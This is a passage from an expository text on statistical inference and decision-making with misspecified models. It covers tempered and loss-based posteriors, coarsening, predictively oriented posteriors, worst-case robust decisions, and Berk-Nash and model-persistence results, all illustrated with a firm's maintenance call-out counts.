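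This does not contradict the results for SafeBayes. The theorem applies once the posterior has concentrated, and with 50 coefficients that takes many observations. McLatchie and colleagues agree that the power can matter in small samples. For example, a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of landing tails in all of its first five tosses. After those tosses, a very large power would make the predicted probability of heads almost zero, while with a smaller power the prior would keep it from falling that low.

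### Updating with a loss function

In 2016 Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gave a justification for updating that does not require a true model. They treated the posterior as the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions v over the parameter, the analyst chooses the one that minimizes

Σ v(θ) ℓ(y, θ) + KL(v, w)

The first term is the average loss on the data, and the second penalizes distance from the prior w. The solution is

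w(θ | y) ∝ w(θ) exp[−ℓ(y, θ)]

If the loss is −log q_θ(y), this update is Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is therefore a reasonable compromise between the data and the prior, even if every member of the model is false, for anyone who accepts this loss as the measure of fit to the data and the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of distance from the prior. Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence also ensures that analyzing the data in two batches gives the same answer as analyzing them together.

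Analysts can then choose a loss for the quantity they care about. For example, if the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the counts and a number m, they get a posterior for the median number of call-outs without modelling how the counts are distributed.

Analysts can also choose a loss that limits the influence of outliers. This changes which of the model's distributions they select, but all of them are still wrong. Suppose a clerk at the firm types 400 instead of 4 for one of 100 buildings. The log score penalizes improbable observations without limit, so the estimated Poisson rate jumps from 4 to about 8. With a loss based on total variation distance, the mistake would barely change the estimate. But the Poisson distribution nearest the true process in total variation has a rate of about 3.0, because this measure also gives less weight to buildings that really are busy.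 A firm that used that rate to budget for the total number of call-outs would set aside a quarter too little.

The scale of the loss also affects the posterior. If the firm records response times in minutes instead of hours, every absolute difference is 60 times as large. The posterior for the median becomes about eight times narrower, although the data contain the same information. Analysts therefore multiply the loss by a constant, which they have to choose just as they choose the power η.

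*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that loss-based updating is a coherent way to choose a randomized decision rule, but that its results express beliefs only when the loss is the log score. If so, the firm could use a posterior for the median based on absolute differences to decide which medians to act on, but not to judge how probable each one is.

### Conditioning on approximate agreement

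Bayes' rule conditions on the data being exactly what the analyst observed. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, proposed conditioning on a weaker statement, that data from the model would be close to the observed data. The analyst has to specify how close. If the allowed Kullback-Leibler divergence has an exponential distribution with rate α, the result is approximately a power posterior with

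η = α / (α + n)

The power falls as the sample grows, so n observations never count for more than α observations. With α = 50, 100 buildings count as 33 and 10,000 buildings count as just under 50. The adequate bootstrap similarly limits the effective sample size to one at which the model still looks plausible.

Because this posterior never concentrates on one member, the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues does not cover it. Whether this lack of concentration is an advantage depends on the question. With 10,000 buildings, the firm can estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.035, but the coarsened posterior for the Poisson rate has a standard deviation of 0.28, so it discards most of the information in the data about the mean. For the probability of no call-outs, it gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.011 to 0.032. This is wider than the interval from Bayes' rule but still far below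 the true value of 0.111, because the error is in the shape of the distribution, which more uncertainty about the rate does little to correct.

### Posteriors aimed at prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, changed what the posterior is supposed to achieve. Bayes' rule minimizes

Σ_i average of [−log q_θ(y_i)] + KL(v, w)

where the average is over the candidate posterior v. A predictively oriented posterior minimizes

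Σ_i −log [average of q_θ(y_i)] + KL(v, w)

The predictively oriented posterior takes the logarithm after averaging over the model's members, whereas SafeBayes takes it before. Mixtures therefore get credit for predicting well under the predictively oriented posterior, which is designed for prediction, but not under SafeBayes, which is designed to find the best single member. Like stacking, the predictively oriented posterior is designed to find the best combination, but it combines the members of one model.

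In the counts example, this helps with the Poisson model but not with the geometric model. In the Poisson model, the posterior approaches the real distribution of rates across buildings, so the predicted probability of no call-outs becomes correct. In the geometric model, no mixture has a better expected log score than the single geometric distribution with mean 4. The posterior therefore concentrates on that distribution, as it does under Bayes' rule, and the predicted probability of no call-outs stays at 0.200.

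McLatchie and colleagues proved that this contrast holds in general. If some mixture is closer to the truth than any single member, their method predicts better than Bayes' rule in large samples. If a mixture can match the truth exactly, the method's prediction intervals approach the right coverage as the sample grows. They tested the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, predicting redshift, the stretching of their light, from brightness at different wavelengths. The method's prediction intervals had much better coverage than those from Bayes' rule, which were overconfident in the tails.

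For the call-outs, the standard deviation of this wide posterior approaches 2.8, which describes how much the buildings differ. It is easy to mistake this for uncertainty about the average rate and conclude that the average could plausibly be 2 or 6, even with 10,000 buildings.

The shape of the posterior can mislead too. On 5,988 putts by professional golfers, the method gave a posterior with two peaks for the effect of distance on success. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that there may be two groups of golfers, but the peaks could arise because the logistic curve they fitted has the wrong shape. In 2002, Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan used a curve derived from the geometry of the ball and the hole, which fits well without any groups.

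The method also lacks a simple way to update the posterior when one more observation arrives, and standard sampling programs cannot compute the posterior directly. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, removed much of the sampling difficulty by replacing the single parameter with m copies, whose average prediction is scored against the data. Standard programs can sample the copies, and the error from using finitely many shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

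Other researchers have begun to apply the idea. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends it to Gaussian processes. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) tested a related method on increasingly misspecified models. The estimated parameters still moved away from their true values, though at the highest level of misspecification tested they moved less than under standard inference. The wider predictions gave high probability to the observed data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a predictively oriented posterior to check whether the standard Bayesian analysis is adequate.

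### Whether the choice of power or loss is arbitrary

Once an analyst has stated a prior and a likelihood, the rules of probability determine the posterior, but they do not determine the power or loss used in a modified Bayes' rule. A critic can therefore object that analysts may adjust the power or loss until they like the result.

Researchers have proposed many ways to set the power, including matching the coverage of intervals, the results of a bootstrap or the expected gain in information. Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin compared such methods and found, according to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), that none dealt with severe misspecification in every case, although one designed to achieve coverage tended to do so. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) give conditions under which estimates remain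 reliable when the data determine the power, but they say how to choose it in practice is an open question.

In some problems, no fixed power is right. For the fair coin with hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4, a power of 0.14 would reduce the posterior probability of 3/4 after 52 heads in 100 tosses from 98.8 percent to a more reasonable 65 percent. After 5,020 heads in 10,000 tosses, the evidence is about equally weak, but getting 65 percent would take a power of 0.014. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle every problem caused by misspecification.

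Defenders can reply that a power sometimes follows from a clear assumption. Jewson mentions a result by Davide Agnoletto and others that specifying only the mean and variance of the data can lead to a power posterior. In the counts example, if the analyst assumes only that the variance is three times the mean, the standard method for such partial assumptions raises the Poisson likelihood to the power 1/3. The same power corrected the intervals, and the analyst can estimate it from the observed mean and variance.

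Bissiri and his colleagues could also answer that Bayes' rule involves a choice of loss too, since it uses the log score. Their argument about batches also supports a fixed power, but not one that depends on the sample size. With α = 50, Miller and Dunson's rule counts 100 buildings as 33 if the firm analyzes them together. If the firm analyzes two batches of 50, using the first posterior as the next prior, each batch's likelihood is raised to the power 1/2 and the 100 buildings count as 50.

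### The repair Lindley would probably choose

Lindley did not discuss these updates in his papers on small worlds, but his demand for coherence suggests he would favor enlarging the model. For the analyst who considered only Poisson rates of 2 and 4 and saw a count of 6, Bayes' rule gave rate 4 a probability of 0.90, whereas raising the likelihood to the power 1/3 gives it 0.67. Lindley would probably say that an analyst who prefers 0.67 does not believe the stated likelihood and should replace it with one that expresses the doubt. He recommended this approach when he embedded the normal distribution in the t family.

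Grünwald and van Ommen offer a partial answer. They show that, in their setting, a small enough power gives the same posterior as Bayes' rule applied to a different model, whose members are

p(y) × [q_θ(y) / q_θ*(y)]^η

where q_θ* is the nearest member of the original model. At θ = θ*, the ratio is 1 and the expression is the true process p, so the new model is well-specified. Changing the update can therefore amount to changing the model. But nobody could write this model down beforehand, because it contains p, so it would not satisfy Lindley's demand that analysts state what they believe.

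In the counts example, enlarging the model works better than raising the likelihood to a power if the analyst chooses the negative binomial family, which also corrects the predicted number of zeros. But an analyst who attributes the extra zeros to vacant buildings gets a model that implies a variance of 5.8 instead of 12. With 100 buildings, its 95 percent intervals for the mean would contain the true value only about 83 percent of the time. The Poisson model with a power of 1/3 would give better intervals for the mean, even though it predicts the zeros badly.

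## Making decisions with a model known to be wrong

People who have only a wrong model may still have to act on it. Suppose each call-out uses one spare part, and the maintenance firm leaves a week's supply of parts in every building. It accepts running short in up to 10 percent of buildings. Under the Poisson distribution with mean 4, six parts are too few in 11 percent of buildings and seven in 5 percent, so the firm stocks seven. Under the true process, seven parts are too few in 14 percent of buildings.

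### Error rates calculated inside the model

The firm would need to know the true process to find the average loss from a decision rule. Betancourt explained in 2018 that analysts instead calculate the expected loss under each member of their model. A frequentist then reports the largest of these expected losses, while a Bayesian averages them using the prior.

For example, the expected squared error in estimating a Poisson rate λ from 100 buildings is λ/100. This is 0.04 for a rate of 4 and 10 for a rate of 1,000, so the largest value depends on absurd rates unless the firm excludes them. Averaging over an exponential prior with mean 4 avoids this problem and gives 0.04. But the actual squared error is 0.12, because the counts are not Poisson.

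The firm's stocking rule has the same weakness. If the firm knew λ, the rule would keep shortages at or below 10 percent for every member of the Poisson family. This guarantee fails because the true process is not in that family.

Betancourt notes that it is hard to say how such guarantees weaken as the model becomes a worse approximation. The guarantees also apply only to the exact model and decision rule the analyst studied, so they become suspect if the analyst adjusts the model after seeing the data. He therefore recommends using these calculations mainly to find methods that perform badly even when the model is right.

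### Guarding against nearby distributions

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This doesn't help the firm, because any finite stock could be too small. Building on control theory, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent considered only distributions within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence C of the model. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) brought this approach to statistics.

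Let q be the model's distribution, L(k) the loss if a building has k call-outs, and r another distribution that might be true. The worst case is the r with the largest expected loss, Σ r(k) L(k), among those with KL(r, q) ≤ C. For a suitable positive number η, this is the r that minimizes

KL(r, q) − η Σ r(k) L(k) = Σ r(k) log [r(k) / (q(k) exp[ηL(k)])]

Let Z be the sum of q(k) exp[ηL(k)] over all k, and define

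r*(k) = q(k) exp[ηL(k)] / Z

The expression to minimize is then KL(r, r*) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on r, the minimum is at r = r*. The worst-case distribution is therefore the model's probabilities multiplied by the exponential of the loss and rescaled to sum to one. A larger η moves r* further from the model, and the analyst increases η until the divergence reaches C.

Watson and Holmes point out that finding the worst case uses the same mathematics as updating with a loss function, but with the sign reversed, so it favors outcomes with large losses rather than parameter values with small ones. They assume that losses have an upper limit, because otherwise the normalizing constant Z can be infinite.

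In the stocking example, let the loss be 1 if a building needs more than seven parts and 0 otherwise. If s is the probability of a shortage under r*, its divergence from the Poisson distribution is

s log(s / 0.051) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s) / 0.949]

Suppose the firm sets C to 0.40, which happens to be the true process's divergence from the Poisson distribution. Solving for s gives 0.338. The table shows the probability of a shortage for three stock levels.

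| Parts per building | Poisson | Truth | Worst case within 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.1% | 14.3% | 33.8% |
| 9 | 0.8% | 7.5% | 18.0% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 8.4% |

To keep shortages below 10 percent, a firm that knew the truth would stock nine parts, and one that planned for the worst case would stock 12.

The worst case depends on what the firm wants to avoid. If the loss is the number of missing parts, a stock of seven gives an expected loss of 0.08 parts per building under the Poisson distribution, 0.51 under the true process and 0.81 in the worst case.

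### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The 33.8 percent comes from a strange distribution, in which a building is nearly five times as likely to have eight call-outs as seven. If the firm stocked eight parts, the jump would be at nine instead. No real process adapts to the firm's stock in this way. If the firm considered only negative binomial distributions with mean 4 and a divergence of at most 0.40, the worst case would be the true distribution, which gives 14.3 percent. But the firm would need to know that the main danger is variation between buildings before it could narrow the set this way.

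For a small C, the worst case adds approximately

√(2C × variance of the loss)

to the expected loss, so the method penalizes actions with variable losses. Watson and Holmes give a fictitious example of a health authority that can either fund a vaccine or keep treating people who fall ill. Not funding the vaccine has a slightly lower expected loss, but the loss is more variable, and a very small C is enough to reverse the choice. Watson and Holmes also tried drawing distributions at random around the model, without favoring bad outcomes. Not funding the vaccine then remained at least as likely to be the better choice, even when the random distributions differed greatly from the model. The decision is therefore sensitive to errors that make bad outcomes more common, but not to errors in general.

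Watson and Holmes consider the choice of C an open problem. They suggest looking at how much probability the worst case moves toward large losses. In their study of breast cancer screening, divergences of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 corresponded to moving 2, 5 and 10 percent of the probability. They also mention McCulloch's 1989 proposal to make a divergence easier to interpret by translating it into an error about a coin. For instance, a divergence of 0.40 is equivalent to giving a fair coin a 0.87 probability of heads.

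If the model has passed its checks, the firm need not guard against distributions that its records make very implausible. With 100 buildings, a distribution at a divergence of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from the model, since even if it were true, its total log likelihood would be only 2 higher on average. The worst case for seven parts is then a 10 percent chance of a shortage. This is still too low, because the Poisson model fails its checks and is much further than 0.02 from the truth. The firm would learn more by counting how many of the 100 buildings had more than seven call-outs, which would be about 14. The worst-case method is more useful when no such records exist, for example for a type of building the firm has never serviced.

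The analyst also has to choose the distribution at the center of the set. Watson and Holmes use the distribution of whatever determines the loss, which may be the posterior for a parameter. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) objects that this posterior is very concentrated in large samples, so a fixed C can make a decision look robust when the model is badly wrong. With 10,000 buildings, the posterior for the Poisson rate has a standard deviation of 0.02. Distributions within 0.40 of that posterior can raise the average rate only to about 4.02, which increases the probability of a shortage from 5.1 to 5.2 percent. The firm avoids this problem if it centers the set on the predicted distribution of call-outs, as in the table.

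C can also change with experience. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies decision makers who worry less about misspecification when their model has explained past observations well. In the long run they may act like ordinary Bayesians or remain cautious, depending on how quickly they become dissatisfied when the model fails to explain the evidence.

### Doubting every model on the list

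Often there are several plausible models, as in climate policy. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate uncertainty about which model is right from the fear that all of them are wrong. In terms of losses, a version of their rule gives each action the score

max over r of [Σ r(k) L(k) − κ × min over q in Q of KL(r, q)]

where Q is the set of models and lower scores are better. The decision maker considers every distribution r but subtracts a penalty for its distance from the nearest model in Q. The constant κ measures confidence that one of the models is right. As κ grows without limit, only the models in Q still matter, and the score becomes the largest expected loss among them. This limiting case is the max-min rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989.

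Suppose the firm considers both the Poisson and the geometric distribution with mean 4. Seven parts are too few in 5 percent of buildings under the Poisson and 17 percent under the geometric, so the max-min score is 0.17. With κ = 1, the score rises to 0.25, which is the 35 percent chance of a shortage under another distribution minus that distribution's penalty of 0.10.

The max-min rule is cautious enough here because the true figure, 14 percent, is between those of the two models. In other cases, the true figure can fall outside that range. If sending a technician pays only when a building has at least three call-outs, the firm loses money on buildings with one or two. These make up 22.0 percent of buildings under the Poisson model and 28.8 percent under the geometric, but 29.6 percent in reality. The excess over the geometric figure is small in this example, but the max-min rule does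 not limit how large it could be.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also define a stricter comparison, in which one action is better than another only if it scores better under every model, after allowing for that model's possible errors. This comparison leaves some pairs of actions unranked, and the firm can use the cautious score above to choose between them. An extension of their theory lets people weight the models instead of always planning for the worst one.

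A hypothesis can be a set of distributions, which describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. Peter Walley developed a general theory of such sets in the 1990s, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later used them in infra-Bayesianism, a theory for learners whose environment is too complex for any of their exact hypotheses to be true. The learner plans for the worst distribution in the set. For instance, the firm could suppose only that the counts have mean 4 and variance 12, which is true but doesn't specify a distribution. The set would then include a distribution in which four sevenths of buildings have one call-out and the rest have eight, so seven parts would be too few in 43 percent of buildings.

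### When actions shape the data

So far the firm's choices have not affected its records. Suppose now that it records only the parts each building uses, and mistakes this for the number needed. With seven parts in stock, a building that needs ten is recorded as needing seven, so the recorded average is 3.5 instead of 4. A Poisson distribution with mean 3.5 implies six parts are enough, so the firm reduces its stock to six. The recorded average then falls to 3.3, but six parts still seem enough, so the firm stops adjusting. It believes 5 percent of buildings run short, when 20 percent do.

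Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed a general theory of such situations. For one person, let σ(x) be the share of the time that the person takes action x. The distance of parameter value θ from the truth is then

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) KL(p_x, q_θ,x)

where p_x is the true distribution of results after action x, and q_θ,x is the distribution that the model predicts. A Berk-Nash equilibrium satisfies two conditions:

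1. Every action the person takes is the best one according to their beliefs.
2. Those beliefs give positive probability only to values of θ that minimize K.

The second condition comes from Berk's theorem that the posterior concentrates on the members of a model nearest the truth. Here, the nearest members depend on the person's actions. Actions never taken have no weight in K, so the data do not correct beliefs about them. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under mild conditions, at least one equilibrium exists, and that if people's behavior settles down as they learn, it settles on an equilibrium.

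In one of their examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that

second performance = first performance + effect of feedback + noise

The instructor wants the second performance to be good but dislikes giving dishonest feedback. Praising a below-average performance or criticizing an above-average one has a cost of κ times the performance's distance from the average. (This κ is unrelated to the one in the previous section.)

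Suppose κ is 2 and the instructor begins honestly, praising every performance above 0 and criticizing the rest. The criticized students average −0.80 on their first attempt and 0 on their second, so criticism seems to raise performance by 0.80. Praise seems to lower it by the same amount, because the praised students fall from 0.80 to 0. The instructor concludes that criticism is better than praise by 1.60, which outweighs the cost of dishonesty for any performance below 0.80, and starts criticizing those performances too. Repeating the calculation raises the threshold for praise to 0.87 and then to its equilibrium, 0.88. The instructor now criticizes 81 percent of students, including most of the above-average ones, and bears an average cost of 0.26 per student for no benefit.

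The instructor's model correctly predicts the average change after praise and after criticism, so experience seems to confirm it. But it also implies that, among students who receive the same feedback, those who do better the first time will tend to do better the second time. A plot of the two performances would show that this is false. The firm could discover its mistake in a similar way, by comparing the 26 percent of its buildings that use exactly six parts with the 7 percent its model predicts.

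Some wrong models still lead to the right action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker facing a progressive tax does not realize that the marginal rate rises with income. Suppose someone earns $40,000, pays $8,000 in tax, and would pay 40 cents of each additional dollar. A worker who takes the average rate, 20 percent, to be the rate on additional income will work too hard. A worker who fits a straight line to tax and income will estimate a constant marginal rate of about 40 percent. This estimate is wrong at other incomes but right at the worker's own, so the worker makes the best choice.

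The people in these examples don't suspect that their models are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies players who are unsure which model best describes their opponents and doubt that any model is exactly right. It evaluates the players' options with rules like those of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues.

### Which wrong models survive competition

People can also replace a model when another explains the data better. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 as *Robust Misspecified Models*), Ba asked which wrong models would survive such comparisons. Ba's decision maker uses one model at a time and switches to a rival when its marginal likelihood is more than α times that of the current model. Ba cites Savage's remarks on small worlds to explain why the decision maker does not average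 over all the models.

In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 1.5 or 5. Sales are

(a + talent) × demand + noise

The artist's talent is 1 and demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best. The artist doesn't know the demand and has a fixed, mistaken belief about talent.

An overconfident artist believes their talent is 2. At an effort of 1, average sales are 4, so the artist infers that demand is 1.33. With demand that low, an effort of 0 seems better. Average sales then fall to 2, which implies a demand of 1, and an effort of 0 still seems best. The artist's model now predicts sales perfectly, so even the true model can't fit the new data better.

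An underconfident artist believes their talent is 0. At an effort of 1, they infer a demand of 4 and increase their effort to 2, where they infer a demand of 3 and return to 1. The artist keeps moving between the two levels, and no single value of demand fits both. Evidence against the model therefore accumulates until the artist abandons it, however large α is. Ba concludes that overconfidence is more likely to last than underconfidence.

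Ba proved that a wrong model can survive against every rival, including the truth, if it meets two requirements. Someone using the model must be able to settle into behavior for which its predictions are exactly right, and the prior must give the parameter values behind those predictions a probability greater than 1/α. For example, suppose the overconfident artist gives a demand of 1 a prior probability of 0.5 and always chooses an effort of 0. A demand of 1 then predicts the data as well as the truth does, so the true model's marginal likelihood is at most twice that of the artist's model. If α is 10, the artist never switches to the true model. A different rival could still overtake the artist's model by fitting the noise, so survival has a positive probability but is not certain.

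The prior requirement can favor simple wrong models over complicated correct ones, which spread their prior probability over more possibilities. Ba applies this to politics. Suppose the truth is moderate, but some people believe it must be either left-wing or right-wing, and they underestimate how much the media slant their reports. The reports of a left-leaning outlet can then match exactly what these people would expect if the truth were left-wing. Even someone who starts with the correct model but is almost certain the truth is left-wing will probably switch to the wrong model, because the reports are less one-sided than the correct model predicts for a left-wing truth.

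These results depend on how people compare models. In Ba (2025), *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”*, the decision maker compares the best-fitting member of each model instead of averaging over the prior. A rival with enough members can then always fit the noise better, so no model persists against every rival, however high the threshold. This makes both wrong and correct models easier to abandon. Fudenberg and Lanzani, in *Which misspecifications persist?*, instead assume that models spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs. A wrong model can then persist against a rival that fits the data better, if the better fit would lead people to choose a worse action.

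Experiments can reveal some of these errors. If the overconfident artist tried an effort of 1 again, average sales would be 4 instead of the predicted 3, and no single value of demand would fit the results at both effort levels. But the artist expects the change in effort to reduce profit by 0.5, when it would increase profit by 0.5. Ba found that the main results also hold for people who plan ahead, so even someone who understands the value of information may never run the experiment.
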